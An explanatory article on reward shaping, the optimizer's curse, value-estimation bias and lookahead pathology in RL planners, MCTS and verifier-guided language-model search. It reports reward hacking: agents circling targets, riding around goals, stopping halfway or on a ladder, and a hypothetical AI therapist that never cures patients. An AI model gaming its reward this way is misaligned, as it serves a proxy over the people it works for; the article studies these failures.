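*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) recounts two well-known results. An agent in a boat-racing game got rewards for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap. An agent riding a simulated bicycle got rewards for moving closer to its goal, and it learned to ride around the goal indefinitely.

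Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a way to avoid this in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), known as its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the additions total γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If every ending has potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the order of policies stays the same.

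For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, each metre towards the goal adds 1 and each metre away subtracts 1, so riding in a full circle adds nothing. The condition on endings matters here because if a crash ends the run 30 metres from the goal and the designer leaves the potential at −30, the shaping adds a penalty of 30 for crashing there.

When a search stops after T steps, the same sum of shaping rewards equals γᵀΦ(s_T) plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is what Φ would contribute as an evaluation function, so a designer who uses Φ for both shaping and evaluation counts its estimate of future reward twice.

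### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show that even a small confusion can ruin an agent's behaviour. The agent starts in a common state worth 0. Each attempt to leave has a small probability of success, and success takes the agent to a halfway state worth −1. From there it can stay or move on to a goal state worth a large amount M, after which it returns to the common state.

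If M is 20 and the chance of leaving is 1 in 100, an agent that keeps heading for the goal averages about 0.19 per step. If the designer then gives the halfway state a reward of +1 because it leads to the goal, staying there forever earns 1 per step under the new reward, while the full cycle earns about 0.21. The agent's best plan is then to stay, which has a true payoff of −1 per step, the worst possible. Any reward above about 0.2 for the halfway state has this effect, even though 0.2 is only 1% of the reward at the goal.

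The error can affect a planner at decision time as well as an agent in training. A planner with a perfect model and this reward would also stop halfway. It would continue to the goal if it kept the true rewards and used the states' true long-run values only at the points where its search ended.

Rewards learned from people's choices are prone to this confusion. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Similarly, people comparing two short clips of an agent may prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a better outcome. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people compare only what happens within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, this method can learn the value function plus a constant and treat it as the reward. In their example, the resulting agent stays in the halfway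 state.

They expect trouble in environments with two features. The agent can't return often to states with high reward, and it can easily return to states with low reward but a good prospect of more later. The game Montezuma's Revenge has both features, because finishing the level ends the game and the agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key. In an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018), an agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

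Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer periods. An AI that learned to value the short abstentions for their own sake might keep prompting them and never cure the patient, since a cured patient would leave. The theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, not this one. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of confusion, an exact mixture of reward and value, is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

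### Disasters that the data rarely contain

A learned evaluation is limited by its examples, and few of them are disasters. Suppose a situation leads to a disaster worth −100,000 once in every 100,000 runs on average, so that the disaster contributes −1 to the average payoff. A training set of 100,000 such runs has about a 37% chance of containing no disasters, in which case the estimated contribution would be 0, and about a 26% chance of containing two or more, in which case it would be −2 or worse. Search makes the problem worse because it favors positions whose estimates are too high.

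Designers can deliberately add rare situations to the training data. KataGo tries an alternative move, often a poor one, in 2.5% of training positions so that the network learns how to punish moves a strong player would avoid. Some training games also start from very unusual openings. But to save time, KataGo keeps as few as 10% of the positions in which one side has almost no chance of winning, so it learns less from them.

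*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied forgetting in deep Q-networks, which learn the value of each action from a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids a disaster, examples of it drop out of the store. The network gradually forgets that the action leading to it was bad, and the agent tries it again. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because the penalty disappears along with the examples.

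The simplest test put an agent on a hill, where standing higher earned more reward but going over the edge ended the run. The agent soon learned to stay back from the edge. With further training, it began moving uphill regardless of its position, and it kept falling off periodically.

Their remedy was a second network, the fear model, which permanently stores the states that came just before each disaster. It predicts the probability of a disaster within a set number of steps, and training subtracts a multiple of that prediction from the agent's target. On the hill, agents with the fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Asteroids, they lost fewer lives and scored higher. In Seaquest, they scored higher but lost lives about as often as before.

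The fear model had to warn the agent early enough for it to recover. In tests of balancing a pole on a cart, some runs failed because the model reacted only in the last five steps, so the researchers lengthened the period to 20 steps. Training the original network more often on its past disasters, without a fear model, did not help.

Before a search can multiply the fear score by a payoff, the designer has to correct the score for how often danger actually occurs. Half of the fear model's training examples came from danger states, however rare those states were in practice. If danger states make up 1% of real experience, a state with a true 1% chance of leading to disaster gets a score of about 50%. Treating that score as a probability would overstate the expected harm fiftyfold.

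## Why search picks overrated moves

An evaluation function can be right on average and still mislead a search. The agent compares many estimates and acts on the highest, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. This happens both when an agent plans at decision time and when it learns values in training.

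### Three options worth nothing

Suppose an agent has three options, each truly worth 0. The errors in its estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (typical size) of 1.

Each estimate has an even chance of falling below 0, so all three do one time in eight, and the highest is above 0 the other seven times. The highest estimate is below x only if all three are, which has probability F(x)³, where F(x) is the probability that a single estimate is below x. This probability is one half when F(x) is about 0.79, so the median of the highest estimate is about 0.82. Its mean is slightly higher, at 3/(2√π), or about 0.85, so on average the agent expects about 0.85 from an option that yields 0.

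The agent loses nothing by its choice here, because the options are equally good. When they differ, it overestimates its choice by less but sometimes picks the wrong option. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values, but an error in their model made most of the published figures too low. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right ones. With a gap of one standard error between neighbouring options, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average, not the 0.22 first published. With a gap of three standard errors, it picks the best option 98% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.07.

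### More candidates, larger overestimates

The more options an agent compares, the more likely it is that one has a very large positive error. *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that the largest of N normally distributed errors with standard error σ averages at most σ√(2 ln N).

To derive the limit, let M be the largest error and t any positive number. e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all N errors X, so its average is at most N × e^(t²σ²/2). That average is also at least e^(t × average of M), because the exponential curve bends upwards. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average of M is at most (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. This expression is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals the limit.

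The table compares it with the actual averages for independent errors when σ is 1. Grossmann calculated the figure for 1,000 options numerically.

| Equally good options compared | Average overestimate of the winner | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The limit holds even if the errors are related, and related errors usually do less damage. For example, if every estimate is too high by the same amount, the agent still ranks the options correctly.

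A deeper search compares many more plans. With three actions per step, there are three one-step plans and 59,049 ten-step plans, and the limit for the ten-step plans is about 4.7 standard errors. A wider search can still be worthwhile because it also finds better plans. Suppose the plans' true values are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors. The best-looking of three plans then has an average estimate of 1.20 and an average true value of 0.60, so it is overestimated by 0.60 on average. The best-looking of 1,000 plans has an average estimate of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29, so it is overestimated by 2.29 on average.

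In a two-player game, the opponent's turns bias the search's value estimates downward, because taking a minimum favours positions that the evaluation function underrates for the agent. The two biases partly offset each other but need not cancel exactly.

The same selection can hide rare disasters. In the earlier example of a disaster that happens once in 100,000 runs, a data set of 100,000 runs had a 37% chance of containing none. If a planner compares ten equally good routes with this risk, each with its own data set of that size, there is a 99% chance that at least one data set contains no disasters. If the other estimates are equal, the planner will choose a route that looks free of disasters.

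### Why underrated moves go unnoticed

Suppose an agent correctly rates most of its moves at 5, but it overrates a move worth 3 as a 6 and underrates a move worth 7 as a 4. It plays the overrated move and gets 3, which reveals that error, but it never plays the underrated move, so nothing shows that the move was worth 7.

A designer who compares predictions with results will therefore find that most of the chosen moves turn out worse than predicted. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would make the predictions more accurate on average, but it wouldn't change which move the search picks. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver make the same point about training in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). Overestimates do no harm if they are uniform, but in practice they differ between states and actions.

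They also distinguish these overestimates from deliberate optimism. Some training methods add a bonus to actions with uncertain values so that the agent tries them and learns what they are worth. The optimizer's curse instead makes an agent overconfident about values it appears to know.

### Why A* can use optimistic estimates

A* is a standard method for finding the lowest-cost route to a goal. It adds each partial route's cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, and always extends the partial route with the lowest total. An estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost is called an admissible heuristic. For road distances, straight-line distance is admissible because no road between two points can be shorter.

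Suppose two roads lead from the start to the goal. The left road reaches its first junction after 2 miles, and the heuristic estimates that 3 miles remain, when 9 actually do. The right road reaches its first junction after 4 miles, and the heuristic correctly estimates that 4 miles remain. The estimated totals are 5 miles for the left road and 8 for the right, so an agent that stopped searching here would go left and travel 11 miles.

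A* extends the left road, where the next stretch costs 6. The cost so far is now 8 and the heuristic adds 2, for a total of 10. The right road now has the lower total, so A* extends it and reaches the goal at a cost of 8. It can then stop, because the left road's total is 10 even with an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost.

The dangerous error in A* is overestimating the remaining cost. If the heuristic had put the right-hand road's remaining cost at 8, the estimated total for that road would have been 12. A* would have followed the left-hand road to the goal at a cost of 11 and stopped without checking the right-hand road, which was better.

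To use this method, the designer must know a lower limit on the remaining cost, and the search must continue until it has a complete route. The search checks the heuristic against the costs in its model, so it won't correct a cost that is wrong in the model. A chess search that stops before the end of the game has no such check, so an overrated position where it stops can determine which move it picks.

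### How averaging hides a refutation

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can overrate a move even when it scores every final position correctly. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which 29 win for the agent and one loses. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the plain average is (29 − 1)/30, or +0.93. The minimax value is −1, because a good opponent will play the one reply that makes the agent lose.

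MCTS reduces this error by trying strong replies more often. In UCT, its most widely used form, each simulation follows the action with the highest

average + c√(ln n / nₐ),

where n is the number of visits to the current situation, nₐ is the number of times the search has tried the action, and c controls how much it explores. At the opponent's turns, the averages count a win for the opponent as +1. After trying all 30 replies once, UCT therefore returns mainly to the refutation. If c is 1 and each visit reveals a reply's true result, the agent's average for the move falls from +0.93 after 30 visits to −0.42 after 100 and −0.88 after 1,000.

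With enough time, UCT finds the best action. But *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) cites an earlier result that this time can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

### Traps in chess

A refutation in a real game often takes several moves, and the search has to find each of them. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied traps, which are chess moves that let the opponent force a quick win. They gave each trap a level, which is the number of moves the win takes, counting both sides. The table gives UCT's scores on one board for each level. UCT searched about as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. The correct score for every trap move is −1.

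| Trap level | UCT's best-rated move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

On each board, UCT still scored another move higher than the one that lost by force, but at levels 5 and 7 the difference was at most 0.01, which gave almost no sign of the forced loss.

More search did not reliably help. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the traps and let it visit ten times as many positions as minimax needed. It soon detected the level-3 trap, but its scores for the deeper ones generally stayed above −0.15. In the level-7 trap, it spent nearly 95% of its time on positions beyond the depth where it could have found the forced win.

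The researchers found traps of this kind in roughly 12% of the positions they took from 47 half-moves into grandmaster games. Such traps are unlikely in Go, where games rarely end abruptly. This may help explain why early MCTS programs did well at Go and badly at chess. The tests predate programs such as Leela Chess Zero, which combine MCTS with learned evaluations, so the scores don't show how today's programs would do.

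In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson tested what they call optimistic moves, which look excellent unless the opponent finds an immediate refutation. They set up a position in a variant of Breakthrough, a game in which players race pawns across a board. White had a clear winning plan, but each side also had an optimistic move. MCTS chose a move for White 1,000 times at each search size.

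Extra pawns give the opponent more replies, so MCTS takes longer to single out the one that refutes an optimistic move. With six pawns per side in the middle of the board, it played White's optimistic move 945 times out of 1,000 after searching 10 million positions. After 50 million, it no longer played that move, but 991 times it needlessly blocked Black's optimistic move. With four pawns per side, it usually found a winning move after 25 million positions. With two, it needed between 1 million and 2.5 million, and with one, it succeeded at 500,000, the smallest search tested.

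### When more search makes the choice worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan found artificial games in which UCT chooses worse moves when it searches more. In the harshest of these, a player in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps the win.

Suppose each turn offers two moves, and compare a winning first move with a losing one. After the opponent's reply, the agent is winning in 100% of the positions below the winning move and 50% of those below the losing one. One move later, the figures are 50% and 25%, and after the next reply they are 75% and 62.5%. The gap halves with each move. If the search spreads evenly through a deep tree, the average scores of the two first moves become almost equal, even if the search scores every position perfectly.

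In these harshest games, UCT became less accurate as it searched more, at every exploration setting tested. The effect almost disappeared when each alternative to the winning move had only a 50% chance of losing. Minimax had the same problem in many of the harsher games, so averaging is not the only cause.

Many chess positions resemble the harsh games. In 40% to 50% of the positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to a good move changed the result. But they didn't show that UCT gets worse with more search in chess. They advise designers to plot decision quality against search time before relying on UCT in a new task.

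### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes what values the designer would expect before seeing it. Suppose true values are normally distributed around m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate V has standard error σ. The corrected estimate is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m).

If m is 0 and both τ and σ are 1, the correction halves every estimate. The average estimate for the best-looking of 1,000 plans then drops from 4.58 to 2.29, which is that plan's average true value.

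A comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example where this correction changes the choice. One box is labeled 50 and holds exactly 50 coins. Nine others hold 45 coins each. The commenter labeled each of the nine by adding the difference between two simulated 20-sided dice rolls to 45, which gave 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labeled 60 looks best, but it holds five fewer coins than the box labeled 50.

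The chooser can detect the problem without opening a box. The difference between two such dice has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 66.5. The nine numbers average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, so real differences between the boxes account for only about 5 of the 71.5. The correction therefore keeps 5/71.5, or 7%, of each number's distance from the average. The 60 becomes 49.4, so the certain 50 is the better choice.

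This calculation estimates the prior from the options themselves. Statisticians call such methods hierarchical, and the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's method is one of them. Nine boxes give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the answer depends on that estimate. If the chooser had reason to think the contents had a standard deviation of 10, the 60 would become 55.4 and would still look best.

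The designer therefore has to know how large the errors are and how much the true values vary. If every estimate is equally accurate and has the same prior, the correction leaves their order unchanged, but it still matters when the alternative has a known value, such as staying parked. Another commenter on the earlier post objects that the corrected numbers are also estimates and that a mistaken prior could hide old errors.

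Shrinking can also weaken a correct warning. With m at 0, τ at 1 and σ at 3, an estimate of −50 becomes −5. This normal prior makes a true value of −50 almost impossible, so the formula treats most of the warning as noise. If real disasters are possible, the prior should include a small chance of a very low value.

### Using a second set of estimates

In training, one common remedy needs no prior. Q-learning, the method behind deep Q-networks, adjusts its estimate of an action's value after each step, moving it towards

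r + γ × (the highest estimated value in the next state),

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. Each update takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates, which introduces an upward error called maximisation bias. Later updates build on that error.

van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, demonstrated the problem with simulated roulette. The agent could walk away for $0 or choose among 170 bets of $1, almost all of which lose about 5 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action, Q-learning with one standard learning rate valued every bet at more than $22.

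The bias can occur even when rewards aren't random. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero but have a mean square of C > 0, at least one action must be overestimated. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver prove that the highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and updates them with separate experience. It uses one set to pick the action that looks best and the other to estimate that action's value. If an action looks best because the first set overestimates it by chance, the second set is unlikely to contain the same error.

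Choosing an action with one set of estimates and valuing it with a second can give a result that is too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. With a single set, the higher estimate averages 1.20. With two sets, the first picks the better action 76% of the time, so the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. The better action's true value, 1, lies between these averages.

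*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that such underestimates can cause training to settle on a policy that isn't the best. Other methods let the designer adjust the bias. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several value estimates for each action, then takes the highest of those values across actions. The number of estimates controls the bias. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) uses an adjustable setting for the same purpose. The right choice depends on the task, so the designer must find it by testing.

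Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver compared a deep Q-network on Atari games with a version called Double DQN, which uses an older copy of the network to value the chosen action. In two games where the original network's overestimates were extreme, its scores fell when the overestimates began. Double DQN had more accurate values and scored higher on several games.

An older copy of a network shares many of its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two sets of estimates in one network with shared earlier layers, which reduced the overestimates in 42 games and improved performance in 47. Two entirely separate networks reduced the overestimates further, often to the point of underestimation, but improved the overall score over Double DQN by 23%, compared with 31% for the shared network.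 More accurate values therefore don't guarantee better play, because changes that reduce bias can also make learning harder.

A designer can use a double estimator without knowing the size of the errors, but needs two sets of estimates whose errors are largely independent. A search-based agent can get a fresh estimate by running new simulations of the move it has picked. If it re-estimates several moves and again picks the highest, the bias returns. New simulations also won't reveal an error in the payoff or the simulator, because both sets of estimates contain it.

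### Between the mean and the maximum

In a tree search, the designer also chooses a backup rule, which calculates a situation's value from the values of the moves that follow it. Coulom compared several rules in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, using Crazy Stone, a program that played Go on a 9×9 board. The mean usually underestimates the prospects of the player whose turn it is, because it includes simulations of weaker moves. When it is the opponent's turn, this underestimate makes the agent's previous move look too good, as in the example with 30 replies. The maximum is too high when there are few simulations, because it often picks the move with the luckiest results.

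Coulom's rule, Mix, combines the mean with the value of the move with the most simulations. On a 9×9 board, the two usually count equally when that move has had 162 simulations, and the move's value counts more after that. The table gives each rule's average error in points of the final score.

| Simulations | Mean | Maximum | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | −1.43 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | +0.13 |
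| 8,192 | −0.62 | +1.47 | +0.32 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.02 |

Coulom measured each error against Mix's value after twice as many simulations, which favors Mix. But the mean and the maximum erred in the expected directions, and the maximum improved greatly with more simulations.

To tune such a rule, a designer needs typical positions and a longer search accurate enough to serve as a reference. Coulom used 1,500 positions from games Crazy Stone played against itself. If the longer search misses a trap, tuning the rule to match it won't help the program avoid that trap. Crazy Stone won 61% of its games against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program, but at most 36% against GNU Go, a more traditional one. Most of its losses to GNU Go came from long tactical sequences that GNU Go easily found.

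## How errors pass through a plan

Because of the optimizer's curse, an agent that plans by search tends to choose plans whose value it has overestimated. How much payoff it loses depends on how the errors combine over the whole plan. The same small error in every estimate can lose the agent a lot of payoff or none, and deeper search can make its decisions better or worse.

### The most a small error can cost

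Suppose an agent knows the rewards and the effects of its actions, but its estimate of each state's value may be wrong by up to e. At every step it looks one step ahead and takes the action with the highest reward plus discounted estimated value. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that this agent's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

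2γe/(1 − γ).

To see why, let L be the agent's loss in the state where it loses most. In that state, the agent picks action b, although action a is best.

1. The agent picked b, so b's estimated total was at least as high as a's.
2. The estimate may be e too high for the state after b and e too low for the state after a. Both errors lie one step ahead, so they are multiplied by γ. If the agent made no further mistakes, choosing b would therefore cost at most 2γe.
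3. The agent may go on making mistakes, but from the next state it loses at most L, which is worth γL now.

Together these give L ≤ 2γe + γL, and solving for L gives the limit. When e is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 1.98, which is 198 times the error in any single estimate.

An agent can come close to this limit by repeating one small mistake. Suppose a robot in a doorway can walk through with no penalty and finish its task, or wait with a penalty of 0.019 per step. The doorway and the room beyond are both truly worth 0, but the robot estimates the doorway at +0.01 and the room at −0.01. Walking through scores 0.99 × −0.01, or −0.0099. Waiting scores −0.019 + 0.99 × 0.01, or −0.0091. The robot therefore waits, and because it faces the same choice at every step, it waits forever, for a total discounted penalty of 1.9.

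Whether 1.98 is a large loss depends on the scale of the payoffs. If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, its return can reach 100, and the loss is about 2% of that. If the only payoff is 1 for reaching a goal, the agent can't lose more than 1, so a limit of 1.98 guarantees nothing.

Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in return doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeded. With γ at 0.99, a goal worth 1 has a present value of only about 0.007 when it is 500 steps away. An error of 0.01 can hide that value, and an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost no return.

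A designer usually doesn't know e, because finding it requires the true values. As a substitute, Singh and Yee describe replacing each estimate with the result of a one-step search and recording the largest change, δ. The error e is then at most δ/(1 − γ). This guarantee is weak. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, e could be as large as 1 and the loss as large as 198.

Similar limits hold for cautious agents. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same formula for agents that at each step apply a risk measure to the next state's value instead of averaging it. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to agents that plan for the worst outcome.

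### Looking further ahead

A search that looks h steps ahead uses its value estimates only at its edge and works backwards from there. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that this is equivalent to looking one step ahead with estimates improved by h − 1 steps of working backwards.

Each of those steps shrinks the largest possible error. If several numbers are each wrong by at most e, their average and maximum are also wrong by at most e. Discounting then multiplies the error by γ. After h − 1 steps the error is at most γʰ⁻¹e, so the limit on the loss becomes 2γʰe/(1 − γ).

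With γ at 0.99, the limit shrinks slowly as the search looks further ahead. Looking 10 steps ahead lowers it from 1.98 to 1.81, and halving it takes a search of 70 steps. With γ at 0.9, seven extra steps halve it.

This calculation assumes that the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a limit for agents whose predictions may also be wrong. In this limit, prediction errors have a separate term that depends on search depth, and the factor γʰ applies only to errors at the edge of the search.

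### Errors in the rewards themselves

Searching deeper gives no such protection against wrong rewards. Suppose the reward the designer sets for each step may be off by up to d. Over an endless run with discount factor γ, these errors can add up to d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ). An agent that searches without limit may overrate its chosen plan by that much and underrate the best plan equally, so it can lose up to 2d/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee obtain the same figure for an agent that looks one step ahead with exact values and wrong rewards.

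For example, suppose an agent chooses between two jobs that last forever. The true reward is 0.019 per step for the first job and zero for the second, but the designer enters 0.009 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Each number is off by only 0.01, yet the agent chooses the second job at any search depth. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it loses 1.9 in total discounted reward.

An error in the payoff for one rare outcome has a smaller effect, because averaging multiplies it by the outcome's probability. In the earlier choice between plans A and B, plan A had a 1% chance of a crash. If the designer scores the crash at −500 when the people affected would score it at −5,000, plan A's average is too high by 45. The agent chooses plan A because it calculates an average of 4.9, but the true average is −40.1.

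### Why most losses are smaller

These limits describe the worst case. An error reduces the agent's payoff only if it changes which action looks best. If the penalty for waiting in the doorway were 0.02 per step instead of 0.019, waiting would score −0.0101. The robot would then walk through at once and lose no payoff, even with the same wrong estimates.

Slightly deeper search can also help far more than the change in the formula's limit on loss. With a penalty of 0.019 for each step of waiting, a robot that looks two steps ahead gives two waits a score of about −0.028 and walking through a score of about −0.010, so it leaves immediately. The formula's limit on its loss has fallen only from 1.98 to 1.96.

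*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains this by comparing a one-step search to a step of Newton's method, a way of solving equations that converges very quickly near the answer. When the estimates are close enough to the true values, reducing their error reduces the loss by a larger proportion, and the loss is often negligible. Looking further ahead widens the range of estimates for which this holds. A designer can't tell from the formula whether a particular planner's estimates are in that range.

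### When deeper search plays worse

In a game without discounting, working backwards neither shrinks nor enlarges the largest possible error, but it can make errors more frequent. In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which minimax chose worse moves when it searched deeper, an effect called lookahead pathology.

Suppose every position is either won or lost for the agent, each turn offers two moves, and a player in a winning position always has exactly one move that keeps it winning. An evaluation function misjudges 10% of positions, independently. When it is the agent's turn in a lost position, both moves lose, but the position looks won if the function misjudges either resulting position. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Likewise, when it is the opponent's turn in a position that is won for the agent, the position looks lost if the function misjudges either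 resulting position. The table gives the resulting error rates for a position where the opponent is about to move.

| Half-moves searched | Lost position looks won | Won position looks lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 27% | 26% |
| 6 | 38% | 35% |

A search that reaches the end of the game makes no errors. If it stops earlier, each extra round in this game makes the result less reliable.

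*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) describes Pearl's own example, a board-splitting game. The players start with a square board covered at random with 1s and 0s. One player cuts it vertically into equal sections, keeps one and discards the rest. The other does the same horizontally. They continue until one square is left, and the horizontal player wins if it contains a 1. The number of 1s on the remaining board predicts the winner fairly accurately, and more accurately as the board shrinks. Yet in large enough games, programs that used this count sometimes played worse when they searched one round further ahead.

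Pearl calculated that an evaluation function's accuracy must improve by more than 50% with each level of depth to avoid the problem in such games. Few functions improve that fast. But many real games can end early, and when a search reaches an early ending, it can use the exact value of that ending instead of an estimate. Pearl suggested that these exact values offset the errors that minimax adds.

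Abramson tested this idea by changing the evaluation function. Games of board splitting never end early, but the winner is sometimes certain before the end. A complete row of 1s, for instance, guarantees a win for the horizontal player, who can always keep the section that contains it. The new function detected three such patterns and otherwise counted 1s as before. Abramson played 100 random games at each search depth for several board sizes. The new function did not show the pathology in any of the cases where the plain count had. It also helped where the plain count behaved normally. In one 12-level game, a horizontal player searching ten levels ahead won 66 of 100 games with the plain count and 90 with the new function. A planner could do the equivalent by recognising situations where success or disaster is already certain and giving them their exact payoffs.

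Another cure is to replace minimax. If the evaluation function gives probabilities of winning, the agent can multiply the probabilities for all the possible replies at each of the opponent's turns, since it wins only if every reply leaves it winning. Abramson reports that rules of this kind removed every pathology observed up to then, but their success didn't explain why minimax works well in chess.

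### Why chess mostly escapes

Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan, they found that the pathology was strongest under three conditions:

- **Many moves per turn.** With five moves instead of two, a lost position in the example above would look won 41% of the time after one turn, instead of 19%.
- **Little similarity between nearby positions.** If both moves from a won position also win, it looks lost only when the function misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time.
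- **A coarse evaluation function.** A function with only a few possible scores often gives good and bad moves the same score.

Chess has many moves per turn, but it mostly fails to meet the other two conditions. A player who is a queen ahead is usually still a queen ahead a few moves later, so nearby positions tend to have similar values. Chess programs also score positions finely, in hundredths of a pawn. Some lines of play end early in checkmate, and a deeper search finds more of them. Faster hardware and deeper search were a major reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.

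Nau and colleagues still found the pathology in certain sub-games of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah. Other researchers have found it in path-finding, where there is no opponent, so designers of route planners can't rule it out either.

### The same failure in Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan describe how unforgiving a game is by its critical rate, written here as κ. A player in a winning position always has one move that keeps the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability κ. UCT's decline with more search, described earlier, was clearest when κ was 1.

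They also prove that this decline must happen under some conditions. UCT's exploration constant c controls how evenly it spreads its simulations. If κ is 1 and UCT runs N simulations with c at least √(N³/(2 ln N)), more search eventually reduces its choice to a random guess, even if it scores every position perfectly. With c that large, UCT visits the whole tree evenly, so the average scores of good and bad moves become almost equal, as in the earlier two-move example.

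In experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan often saw the pathology at values of c much lower than the theorem requires. The theorem alone would not worry a designer, because it requires c to be about 330 for 100 simulations and about 233,000 for 10,000, while the earlier example of UCT used 1. For the experiments, they generated 500 games for each combination of settings and drew the evaluation scores from those that Stockfish gives to real chess positions. With κ at 0.9, accuracy fell mainly in games with many possible moves per turn and at settings that spread the search evenly. Other researchers had proposed more exploration as a remedy for UCT's failures, but in these games it made them worse.

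Two results don't fully fit the 2010 explanation. The pathology appeared even with fine-grained evaluation scores, so a detailed scale isn't enough to prevent it. And UCT showed little sign of the pathology in games like Pearl's, where minimax had failed. Nguyen and Ramanujan could only test small versions of those games, and they suspect that the pathology would affect UCT only in larger, more intricate ones.

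### Language models guided by scorers

Some language-model systems solve problems by search. The model writes several possible next steps, a second model scores them, and the system continues from the one with the highest score. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that designers also train models on the solutions that search finds. This training could turn the scorer's errors during search into lasting errors in the trained model.

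Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this kind of search with asking the model for many independent solutions. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). Of the two scorers, one estimated the chance that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. At every step, the system generated eight candidates for each partial solution it was keeping. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was right.

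With a single finished solution each, search usually did much better than independent attempts. As the number of solutions grew, independent attempts improved faster and overtook search. With 32 each, search was behind by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points on GSM8K and 20 to 30 on MATH. The table shows the difference for one of the models on MATH, where level 5 is the hardest.

| Level | Outcome scorer, 1 solution | Outcome scorer, 32 solutions | Step scorer, 1 solution | Step scorer, 32 solutions |
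|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

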